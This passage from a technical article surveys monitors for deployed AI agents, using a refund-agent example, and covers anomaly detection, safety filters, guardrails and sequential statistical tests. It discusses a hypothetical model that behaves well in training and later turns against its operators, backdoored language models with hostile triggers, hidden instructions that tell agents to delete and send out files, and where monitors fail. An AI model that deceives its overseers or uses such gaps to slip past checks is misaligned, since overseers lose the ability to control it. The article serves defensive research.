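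where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender therefore does well when the altered answers are rare compared with $1/d$.

The result changes when computing power is realistically limited. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, because the attacker can scramble the altered function so that examining its workings gives the defender no useful information. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, they found a defence as fast as running the tree once. The negative result rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every model, but it concerns the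 worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training hides mechanisms this well.

### How detectors did on quirky models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tested practical versions of the idea. It trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The detector had to recognise the Bob behaviour after seeing only the Alice behaviour. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the group trained probes at every layer to predict the model's answer, combined their outputs into one vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for easy Alice questions. It then tested the detector on hard questions.

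The standard measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The first detector averaged 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, but it could have succeeded just by checking for the name Alice. The team therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they had not been given before.

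That made the task harder. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many combinations of measurements and scores on two models. When the detectors judged one case at a time, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they had access to the whole batch of unlabelled test cases, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79. Results varied widely between subjects, as the following averages across all detectors show.

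| Type of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did little or no better than guessing on the population and sentiment questions, even though Llama had learned to answer these as Bob, so there was an anomaly to find. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, evidently because the misconceptions had too little in common with Bob's mistakes.

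Some of the detectors tried to measure the mechanism more directly through attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's activations would change the final answer. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone. The activation-based detectors mostly agreed with each other, and they succeeded where Alice's and Bob's activations formed well-separated groups. So in practice they were measuring how unusual the activations were, which is OOD detection applied inside the model. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results "discouraging", and the team gave the work a lower priority.

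### Obstacles and a newer method

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that work on mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well. According to the account, nobody has turned the hope behind the method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic. The account also suggests that researchers might get around scrambled mechanisms by observing the model throughout training and recording each structure as it forms.

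One difficulty is deciding what counts as the same reason. Suppose the retailer starts accepting returns at parcel lockers, and the agent correctly approves a refund because of a locker receipt. No trusted example contains such a receipt, so a narrow definition of the usual reason produces a false alarm. A broader definition, such as "a document showed that the goods came back", avoids that alarm but also covers a forged receipt. Deliberate deception raises a similar problem. ARC hoped that a model that behaves well in training and later turns against its operators would use a different mechanism when it turns. But if the model was pursuing its own advantage all along, both behaviours have the same underlying reason.

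*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a detector that doesn't require a written explanation of the model's behavior. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts an answer, changes on each example. If two examples depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector averages the correlations between a new case and a set of trusted ones, and treats a low average as suspicious. The new case needs no label because the detector uses the model's own answer in place of the true one.

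The new method was tested on language models with planted backdoors. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On this model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the new method. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and the new method scored 1.00.

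These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the backdoors always led to the same hostile sentence. A simple check on the output would have caught that sentence too, and its strangeness may have helped the detector. The method also requires many runs of the model and a set of examples whose internal processing people already trust. To save computation, Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation monitor that needs little computation, set to a low threshold, and applying their method only to the cases it flags.

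### Does unusual mean unsafe?

OOD detection is useful for safety only to the extent that unusual inputs are the ones a model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested that assumption on image classifiers. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the true one. Everything else is out-of-model-scope, or OMS. The scope belongs to one particular model, and a different model trained on the same data will have a different one.

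Even if an OOD detector identifies unusual inputs perfectly, it can therefore reject some that the model would have handled correctly and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. The unnecessary rejections further reduce availability. It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unusual. One of the classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 80.4% when the researchers doubled the brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

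The main experiment paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unusual images. Three of the nine sets contained kinds of object that the classifier had no label for (*novelty*). Three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, a form of *covariate shift*, in which the appearance changes but the correct label does not. The other three contained *adversarial* images, altered deliberately to make the classifier fail. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 test cases.

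Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In the novelty tests, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It did worse on covariate shift and adversarial images. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images.

Even 93% is too favorable, because the rate depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 6.3% of ordinary images wrong and is tested on 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 novel ones. It makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 on the novel ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of the images are novel, as might happen in everyday use, the same classifier and detector produce 730 errors and catch 100 of them, or 14%.

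The researchers also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's own confidence. The monitors ranked differently at detecting unusual images than at detecting the classifier's errors, so a team that chooses a monitor by its OOD results may not get the one that catches the most errors. One of the monitors draws boxes around the activations of the training images and flags anything outside them. Drawing the boxes without the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the monitor's average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

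Later work has kept both the distinction and OOD detection. Ferreira and colleagues repeat the advice to judge monitors by the errors they catch, but insist that tests should also cover each kind of unusual input that a safety analysis identifies. Dario and colleagues run an OMS monitor alongside checks on the input. Guérin co-authored both papers, so they show how the idea developed but aren't independent support for it.

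### Why unusual inputs are still worth flagging

Neither OOD detection nor OMS detection, as Guérin and colleagues define them, requires examples of failure, so the scarcity of failures in a new system is no reason to prefer OOD detection. The two terms differ in what the monitor is supposed to catch, and all six monitors they tested learned only from the classifier's training data. A team needs known failures to measure a detection rate or to train a probe like the retailer's, but it can start monitoring before it has any.

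A stronger reply is that a check on the input alone can act before the model runs, whereas a probe has to wait for the model's activations. This matters if the model is slow or expensive to run, or if letting it read the input is risky because the input may contain hidden instructions. In addition, some kinds of unusual input are always unsafe. For example, when an image shows an object that the classifier has no label for, every answer it can give is wrong, so every correct novelty alarm prevents an error.

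Suppose the retailer begins to sell gift cards, which the agent has never dealt with. No auditor has marked any decisions about them, so the retailer has no gift-card examples for training the probe. It can still use a score for unusual requests to send the first gift-card refund requests to a clerk before the agent reads them. If the agent then decides some correctly under supervision, the retailer can add those requests to the reference data, and the alarms will become less frequent.

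## How can a monitor tell that events are heading toward harm?

Sending every gift-card request to a clerk is a cautious policy for a retailer that can't yet tell which requests would lead to a loss. A consequence monitor looks for the loss itself. If it can predict the loss from the current situation, it can raise an alarm while someone can still prevent it.

### When failure is already certain

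The theory comes from control engineering. The basic difficulty, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which nobody can avoid disaster. For example, a car approaching a bend too fast is still on the road but may no longer be able to stay on it.

Engineers start by defining a *failure set*, which contains every state that must never occur. The *margin*, written $\ell(s)$, is the signed distance from state $s$ to that set. It is positive while the system is clear of failure and negative once failure has happened. The *safety value* looks ahead:

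$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the situation as the system knows it, $s_t$ is the state of the world $t$ steps from now, and $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The formula finds the smallest margin that will ever occur under each policy, then takes the largest of these values. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure will follow whatever the system does. The *safe set* contains all the situations where $V(z)$ is zero or more, meaning that at least one policy still avoids failure.

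Suppose the retailer pays refunds from a bank account that must never go below zero, so the margin is the balance. On Monday it holds 1,000 pounds. A courier firm will collect 300 pounds on Tuesday, and the landlord will collect 900 pounds in rent on Wednesday. The retailer can order one top-up of 500 pounds from its main account. The top-up takes two days to arrive, so if the retailer orders it on Monday, it arrives on Wednesday morning, just before the landlord collects.

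| | Balance if the retailer orders on Monday | Balance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tuesday | 700 | 700 |
| Wednesday | 300 | −200 |

The safety value is easiest to compute backwards, one step at a time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the rule

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z_a)\}$$

where $z_a$ is the situation after action $a$. On Wednesday the values are 300 and −200. On Tuesday, with the top-up on its way, the value is the smaller of 700 and 300, which is 300. Without it, the value is the smaller of 700 and −200, which is −200. A top-up ordered on Tuesday would arrive on Thursday, a day too late. On Monday the retailer can still choose the better branch, so the value is 300.

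Without a top-up, the account holds 700 pounds on Tuesday and failure is already certain. An alarm set for balances below 200 pounds would not go off until the rent had gone out. Raising the threshold to 800 pounds would trigger an alarm on Tuesday, which is still too late, and would also trigger alarms in many weeks when no large payment was due. To do better, the monitor needs information about the payments and top-ups as well as the balance.

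Whether failure counts as certain depends on which actions the model includes. If the retailer could arrange an overdraft, failure on Wednesday would be avoidable.

### Replacing an unsafe action

A *safety filter* uses this calculation to check each action another system proposes. If the action leads to a situation inside the safe set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a *fallback action* that keeps the system safe.

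Suppose the retailer orders the top-up on Monday, and the agent then proposes a refund of 400 pounds, to be paid out on Tuesday. The balance would be 300 pounds on Tuesday and −100 on Wednesday. The filter therefore rejects the refund, although the account holds enough to pay it today. The fallback is to delay the refund until more money arrives. The filter would allow a refund of 250 pounds, because that would leave 50 pounds in the account on Wednesday.

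This kind of filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, which leaves the agent as free as possible. But if the agent keeps pushing towards that edge, the filter may switch back and forth abruptly. Wang and colleagues compare it with filters built on *control barrier functions*, which limit how quickly the system may approach the edge and make the smallest change that respects the limit. If the retailer's rule were that no action may use up more than half the remaining value, a single action could lower it from 300 to 150 but no further. If the agent requested 250 pounds, such a filter would allow 150 now and hold back the other 100. Its corrections are gentler, but it also interferes with some safe actions.

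For a system with a few variables, a computer can calculate the safety value at every point on a grid. The tutorial does this for a car on a race track, described by its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. The safe region shrinks away from the edge of the track as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. But the method soon becomes impractical. With 100 grid points for each of the five variables, the table has ten billion entries. For an agent whose situation consists of pages of text, engineers have to train a model to estimate the value instead.

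### A filter for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, called ReGuard, by trial and error in simulators. They started with a small language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. ReGuard learned to estimate the safety value of each possible action from a text description of the situation, and the action with the highest estimate served as the fallback. The researchers tested it in three simulated settings.

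In the first simulation, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles, and at each step the agent steers left, right or straight ahead. The researchers began by letting each system steer the whole way, to test its fallback policy on its own. The "privileged" filter reads the exact state of the simulation instead of text and serves as an approximate upper limit on performance. The two "myopic" versions learned from judgements of single actions, one from the privileged filter's judgements and the other from a language model's.

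| System steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judged by the privileged filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models' scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, because the models tested are now old, had no training for the task, and had little or no time to reason. The comparison between the two myopic versions is more useful. Judging one action at a time worked well when the judge already had information about the long-term consequences, but badly when it had to predict them.

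The next test used ReGuard as a filter, taking over from other language models only when it predicted a failure. The researchers mainly compared it with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier they had retrained to recognise actions leading to a crash on the next step. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, which a moving car can't do. It got no more cars to the goal than the unprotected models. Adding a myopic fallback policy, even the good one, hardly helped, because one step before a crash, it was often too late to steer around the obstacle. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model it protected.

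ReGuard's own predictions were less reliable than this suggests. It wrongly flagged only about 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it caught only 56% of those from which its fallback went on to fail, so it overestimated how often it could recover. GPT-5 instead flagged almost every action, including 92% of the unsafe ones and 98% of the safe ones.

The second setting was a shopping site where the agent had to get a cart below a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items. Removing the wrong items early made success impossible, even though the agent could still make further moves. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. With eight carts, each one changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

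In the third setting, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard intervened only on predicted failures, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of the runs still failed. ReGuard intervened on 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. The researchers also told ReGuard the correct direction to steer, so this mainly tested whether it could word the advice persuasively.

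### What the prediction depends on

A filter protects only against the failures that someone has defined. The retailer can easily define failure for its bank account, but it also wants to avoid refusing honest customers, and it has no measure of that. A filter that tracked only the balance would allow every refund to be held forever. Pandya and colleagues fixed the set of failures before training, and they list this as a limitation. Newer filters can take the set as a written instruction, but in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), robot filters worked less reliably when they had to infer the positions of obstacles from images than when they received them directly.

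The simulator also has to predict consequences accurately. A car's movements follow known equations, but nobody has equations for how customers will respond to a delayed refund. ReGuard has no formal guarantee of safety, and even a guarantee would apply only to the simulator's model of the world.

Some guardrails use a language model instead of a simulator to predict what an action will lead to. *SafePred* (2026) reported that this consistently made computer-using agents safer, although the less capable models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with four agents on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. The table shows the change, in percentage points or score points, when a predictor could block actions, compared with no predictor.

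| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on the digital tasks but helped only one on the household tasks. When the agents could consult the predictor but were free to ignore it, the safety score on digital tasks rose for two and fell for the other two. Blocking also increased the amount of text the models had to process by a factor of 6.3 on the digital tasks and 3.2 on the household tasks.

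The gains didn't always come from good predictions. When the researchers inverted the predictions given to Qwen's guardrail, its safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to do harm. In another test, they replaced the prediction with the actual result of running the action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because an accurate report on one action didn't prevent violations later in the task.

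Predicting risks beyond the next action was harder still. Several of the seven predictors that Zhao and colleagues tested caught a much smaller share of these risks, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. This is a serious weakness because the method's main advantage is supposed to be early warning.

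### Limits on actions

A company can also build a filter from its own records. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to change files and whether a person has confirmed the change. Engineers list the possible results of each type of tool call under each combination of facts, then use logs of past work to count how often each result has occurred.

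The method then assumes the worst probabilities that the logs can't rule out. It works backwards, as in the bank example, to find the greatest chance that an agent making the worst permitted choices would cause irreversible harm. If that chance is above a chosen limit, the method forbids calls one by one until the chance falls below it. The resulting table of permitted calls always includes the option to stop and hand over to a person.

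How a monitor treats missing data matters most. In a simulated file system, the logs came from a careful agent that never did anything dangerous. Because the logs contained no accidents, a simpler method gave accidents zero probability, certified the system as safe, and failed every time against an agent trying to do harm. A more cautious method treated any call it had never seen in a given situation as potentially harmful. It forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call, and the hostile agent never succeeded.

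Baheri and Wei also ran seven agents, six of them language models, on 150 tasks each. Some tasks contained hidden instructions to delete and send out files. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its tasks. With it, no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 tasks. Without the filter, 31 of the 39 attacks on one model succeeded. The filter stopped all of them without reducing the share of tasks the model completed.

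The guarantee holds only if the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next. When the researchers left out the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission, but passing the test doesn't prove a list is complete. The facts must also be true, so a wrong warehouse scan would make any rule that relies on it fail.

Many limits need no calculation. The retailer can forbid any refund larger than the original payment, or cap the total for a day. Such a limit is a rough safe set, chosen in advance for a typical day. A daily cap of 300 pounds would have been exactly right for the bank account on Monday, but in a week with no rent to pay it would hold up refunds needlessly.

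Another simple monitor checks task progress. A normal refund might take the agent six steps, from finding the order to booking the payment. If the agent has taken 20 steps without reaching a decision, or has looked up the same order five times, something is probably wrong even if each step was permitted. The monitor can flag this without identifying the cause, but it needs a baseline for normal progress, and it can't detect an agent that makes quick, orderly progress towards the wrong answer. *DreamGuard* (2026) takes a more elaborate approach, in which a small trained model updates an estimate of risk after every step, so that warning signs can add up over a long task.

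### Counting bad outcomes

A rise in the share of wrong decisions also warns of losses to come. But a real rise is hard to distinguish from bad luck when someone checks the count every day. An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data, so the retailer will eventually get a false alarm if it repeats the test daily.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solved this with confidence bounds that stay valid however often anyone checks them. They compute an upper bound $\hat{U}$ on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound $\hat{L}_t$ on the average error rate over the first $t$ cases since. The alarm goes off when

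$$\hat{L}_t > \hat{U} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. Unlike a test for unusual inputs, this method ignores changes that do no harm.

Suppose tests showed that the refund agent's error rate was at most 1.4%, and the retailer tolerates another 0.6 points, so the alarm threshold is 2%. Then the returns policy changes and the real rate rises to 3%. The lower bound is roughly three standard errors below the observed rate, counting decisions from the day of the change. After 500 decisions the bound is about 0.7%, so there is no alarm. It passes 2% after about 2,600 decisions, which is less than three days' work.

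In practice, nobody knows when to start counting, and a long record of good decisions hides a recent rise in bad ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of these tests raises one. The open-source software library MAPIE includes a guide to the basic method.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer cases. It ranks each new prediction error among errors from a reference period. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method works like a series of bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. If the ranks are random, a bettor who starts with one pound has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 pounds, so reaching that amount is good evidence of a change.

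On three data sets, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, while the earlier sequential test needed 537, 603 and 803. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods restarted their tests to look for recent changes. The averages were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for the earlier method.

WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. If the mix of inputs changes, WATCH gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones, which avoids alarms about mild changes. This assumes that WATCH can estimate the change accurately and that the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. An alarm from the main test means that at least one of these assumptions has probably failed. If the input test raises no alarm, the more likely explanation is that the correct answers have changed, as they did with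 the returns policy.

Counts can also mislead when people act on a model's predictions and prevent what it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As clinicians come to trust its warnings, they may prevent more of the predicted deaths, which may change the apparent error rate even if the model is as accurate as before.

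### When the true outcomes arrive late

All these counts depend on true outcomes, which take 30 days to arrive for the refund agent. The alarm that took 2,600 decisions would therefore come about 33 days after the policy changed. By then, at 20 extra mistakes a day, the agent would have made about 660 extra mistakes.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced the missing outcomes with estimates. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors from the input alone. They used old cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold for flagging likely errors, then tracked the share of cases flagged after deployment. The second model can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to rank most large errors above most small ones. In tests on four data sets, these models explained less than 30% of the variation in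 errors but caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones. Usually less than a quarter of their flags were wrong.

Suppose the refund agent makes mistakes on 1% of requests. If such a model catches 60% of those mistakes and one flag in five is wrong, it flags 0.75% of requests. If the error rate then rises to 3% because the retailer is getting more requests of a kind the agent handles badly, the share flagged rises to 1.95%, and the retailer can see the increase without waiting for disputes or audits.

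That calculation assumes that wrong flags stay at 0.15% of requests. The method's guarantee against false alarms also depends on wrong flags not becoming more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but even when it holds, the method can miss failures. With the outdated returns policy, the second model would keep flagging 0.75% of requests while the real error rate tripled. The method is meant to estimate consequences, but it reads only what an input monitor reads, so it also misses failures that don't show up in the inputs.

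Later methods make other assumptions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* presents D3M, which looks for disagreement between predictive models. It ignored many harmless changes, but it can help only when errors come with disagreement. Models that all learned the old returns policy, for example, would give the same wrong answer.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed change on old cases whose outcomes are known. If a tenth of requests suddenly lack a purchase date, the retailer could delete the date from a tenth of its audited requests and run the agent on them again. It first has to find out why the dates are missing, because a broken data feed removes them at random, while a new group of customers without receipts may differ in other ways too. Separating these causes generally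 improved the method's estimates in tests with simulated faults.

A monitor can also obtain a few true outcomes early. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines these with predictions for the rest. If a second model estimates that 1.5% of refunds are wrong, and a random sample of audits shows that its estimates are one percentage point too low on average, the corrected figure is 2.5%. Because the audits use the current returns policy, they can reveal a fault that none of the estimates from inputs would show.

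How much this shortens the delay depends on how many decisions the retailer audits. With the simple count and no help from predictions, the retailer needs about 2,600 outcomes to raise an alarm. If it audits 100 randomly chosen decisions each day, on the day they are made, the alarm comes after 26 days, only a week sooner than if it waits for the usual outcomes. If it audits 500 a day, the alarm comes on the sixth day.

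## Which kind of monitor gives the earlier warning?

Same-day audits remove the 30-day wait for outcomes, but the retailer still needs many audited decisions to tell a real rise in errors from chance. The wait for a fault to show is separate from the time it takes to gather enough evidence of it, and a monitor can shorten one without shortening the other.

### Three parts of the delay

A fault first has to reach the point in the causal chain that the monitor reads. A strange request reaches an input monitor immediately. A wrong refund reaches the ledger as soon as the agent books it, but disputes and audits take 30 days to confirm it. The monitor then has to gather enough evidence. One mismatch in the ledger is enough to hold one refund, but detecting a rise in the share of wrong refunds requires data from many refunds. The final step is the response, such as correcting the sum or pausing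 all payments.

The first two parts make up the detection delay, and the third has to fit into the time left to act. A fault reaches an input monitor first, but that monitor may not raise the earliest alarm, because the evidence at the input may be weak or missing.

### How CUSUM adds up weak evidence

The CUSUM running total, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, is a standard tool for detecting faults that show only across many cases. Each observation $x$ adds $\log(p_1(x)/p_0(x))$ to the total, where $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ before and after the fault begins. If the total would fall below zero, it is set to zero.

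Suppose the retailer's input monitor scores how unusual each request is. The scores normally follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the average rises to 1 after the mix of customers changes. The logarithm then simplifies to the score minus 0.5. In this run of eight requests, the change comes just before the fourth, and the alarm threshold is 3.

| Request | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
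|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

The alarm comes on the fifth request after the change. A monitor that judged each request separately, with a limit of 2, would have raised no alarm.

The floor at zero stops a long normal period from delaying the alarm. Each normal request lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so without the floor a thousand of them would take it to about −500. The total would then need about a thousand requests after the change to return to zero.

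### How fast a monitor can be

A threshold of 3 is too low for daily use, because it would produce a false alarm about every 118 requests, or eight a day. Statisticians write $\gamma$ (gamma) for the mean number of cases between false alarms. If the retailer accepts one false alarm every ten days, $\gamma$ is 10,000. The gaps vary widely around that average, and the chance of a false alarm on any given day is about one in ten.

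The delay also depends on how much evidence each case supplies. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the data after the change from the data before:

$$D = \sum_x p_1(x)\,\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

$D$ is the average amount that one case after the change adds to CUSUM's total, ignoring the floor at zero. If the change makes no difference to the data, $D$ is zero. When the share of wrong refunds rises from 1% to 2%, each wrong refund adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and each correct one subtracts about 0.0102. Since 2% are now wrong, $D$ is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, which is about 0.0039.

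In 1971 Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, showed how the two quantities determine the delay. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, survey Lorden's work and give the result as

$$\text{delay in cases} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

As $\gamma$ grows, no method can have an average delay shorter than about $\ln\gamma / D$ in the worst case, and CUSUM achieves this. Normal data rarely push its total very high, so a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is enough to keep false alarms at least $\gamma$ cases apart on average. After the change, each case adds about $D$, so the total reaches the threshold after about $\ln\gamma / D$ cases.

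Because of the logarithm, cutting false alarms from one in 100 cases to one in 10,000 only doubles the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. For a bell curve that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) applies CUSUM to the right and wrong answers of companies that serve language models, and finds the same relation between the size of a drop in accuracy and the delay.

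### The delay for the refund agent

When $\gamma$ is 10,000, $\ln\gamma$ is 9.21. The table applies Lorden's formula to three changes and gives CUSUM's approximate average delay when the retailer sets each threshold so that false alarms actually come 10,000 cases apart.

| Change | D | Lorden's formula | CUSUM's average delay | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input score shifts by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 18 cases | 15 cases | None |
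| Wrong refunds rise from 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 cases | 670 cases | 30 days |
| Wrong refunds rise from 1% to 20% | 0.43 | 21 cases | 16 cases | 30 days |

The formula is close for the two large changes but too high by a factor of more than three for the small one. It becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare, and one every 10,000 cases is not nearly rare enough for a change this small. A threshold of a little over 3 is enough to meet the retailer's requirement, while 9.21 would put false alarms millions of cases apart.

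Even 670 cases is far fewer than the 2,600 that confidence bounds needed to detect a rise to 3%. Those bounds keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen level, whereas CUSUM allows occasional false alarms. CUSUM is also set up in advance to look for an increase of a particular size.

At 1,000 decisions a day, 15 cases take about 22 minutes, 16 take 23 minutes and 670 take 16 hours. The input score and the jump to 20% therefore provide enough evidence almost equally quickly, and nearly all the difference in warning time comes from the 30-day wait, during which the agent would make about 5,700 extra mistakes. If the ledger check could recognise the same errors when the agent booked them, counting its alarms would reveal the jump in about 23 minutes, even though the ledger is well downstream of the request.

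### When only the inputs have changed

Those rows describe different changes, so they don't show which monitor would detect the same fault first. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.5% of requests about single-item orders and 5.5% of requests about multi-item orders. Requests about multi-item orders normally make up 10% of the total, so the overall error rate is 1%. If a sales promotion raises their share to 30%, the error rate rises to 2% even though the agent hasn't changed.

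A monitor that tracks the number of items gets a $D$ of about 0.15 from each request, about 40 times the 0.0039 that a monitor of true outcomes gets from each decision. CUSUM would need about 40 requests to detect the change in the orders, but the same 670 decisions as before to detect the change in the errors, even if every true outcome arrived instantly.

This follows from a general theorem, the *data-processing inequality*. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, states it in plain words: processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. Applied here, it gives

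$$D(\text{outcomes after} \,\|\, \text{outcomes before}) \;\le\; D(\text{inputs after} \,\|\, \text{inputs before})$$

The same process has to turn inputs into outcomes before and after the change. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) express this condition as two input distributions passing through the same channel. The channel can be random, so the agent need not give the same answer to the same input every time. In the refund example, information is lost because most orders with several items still get a correct refund, and an error count leaves those orders out.

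The inequality also assumes that the monitor reads the inputs in full. Real monitors usually reduce each request to a score, and this processing can lose evidence. If the retailer's score depends mainly on wording, the promotion might shift the average score by only 0.05 standard deviations. $D$ would then be 0.00125, and CUSUM would need about 1,500 requests, more than twice as many as with a direct count of wrong refunds. The score would still give the earlier alarm if the true outcomes took 30 days to arrive, but not if auditors could check every decision immediately.

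*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows in an experiment how much evidence a score can lose. Detectors had to notice when a language model began to write something unfounded, using texts in which people had marked such passages. For each token (a word or part of a word), they used 33 measurements, including the model's own probabilities. With a false alarm every 100 tokens on average, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 1.3 tokens.

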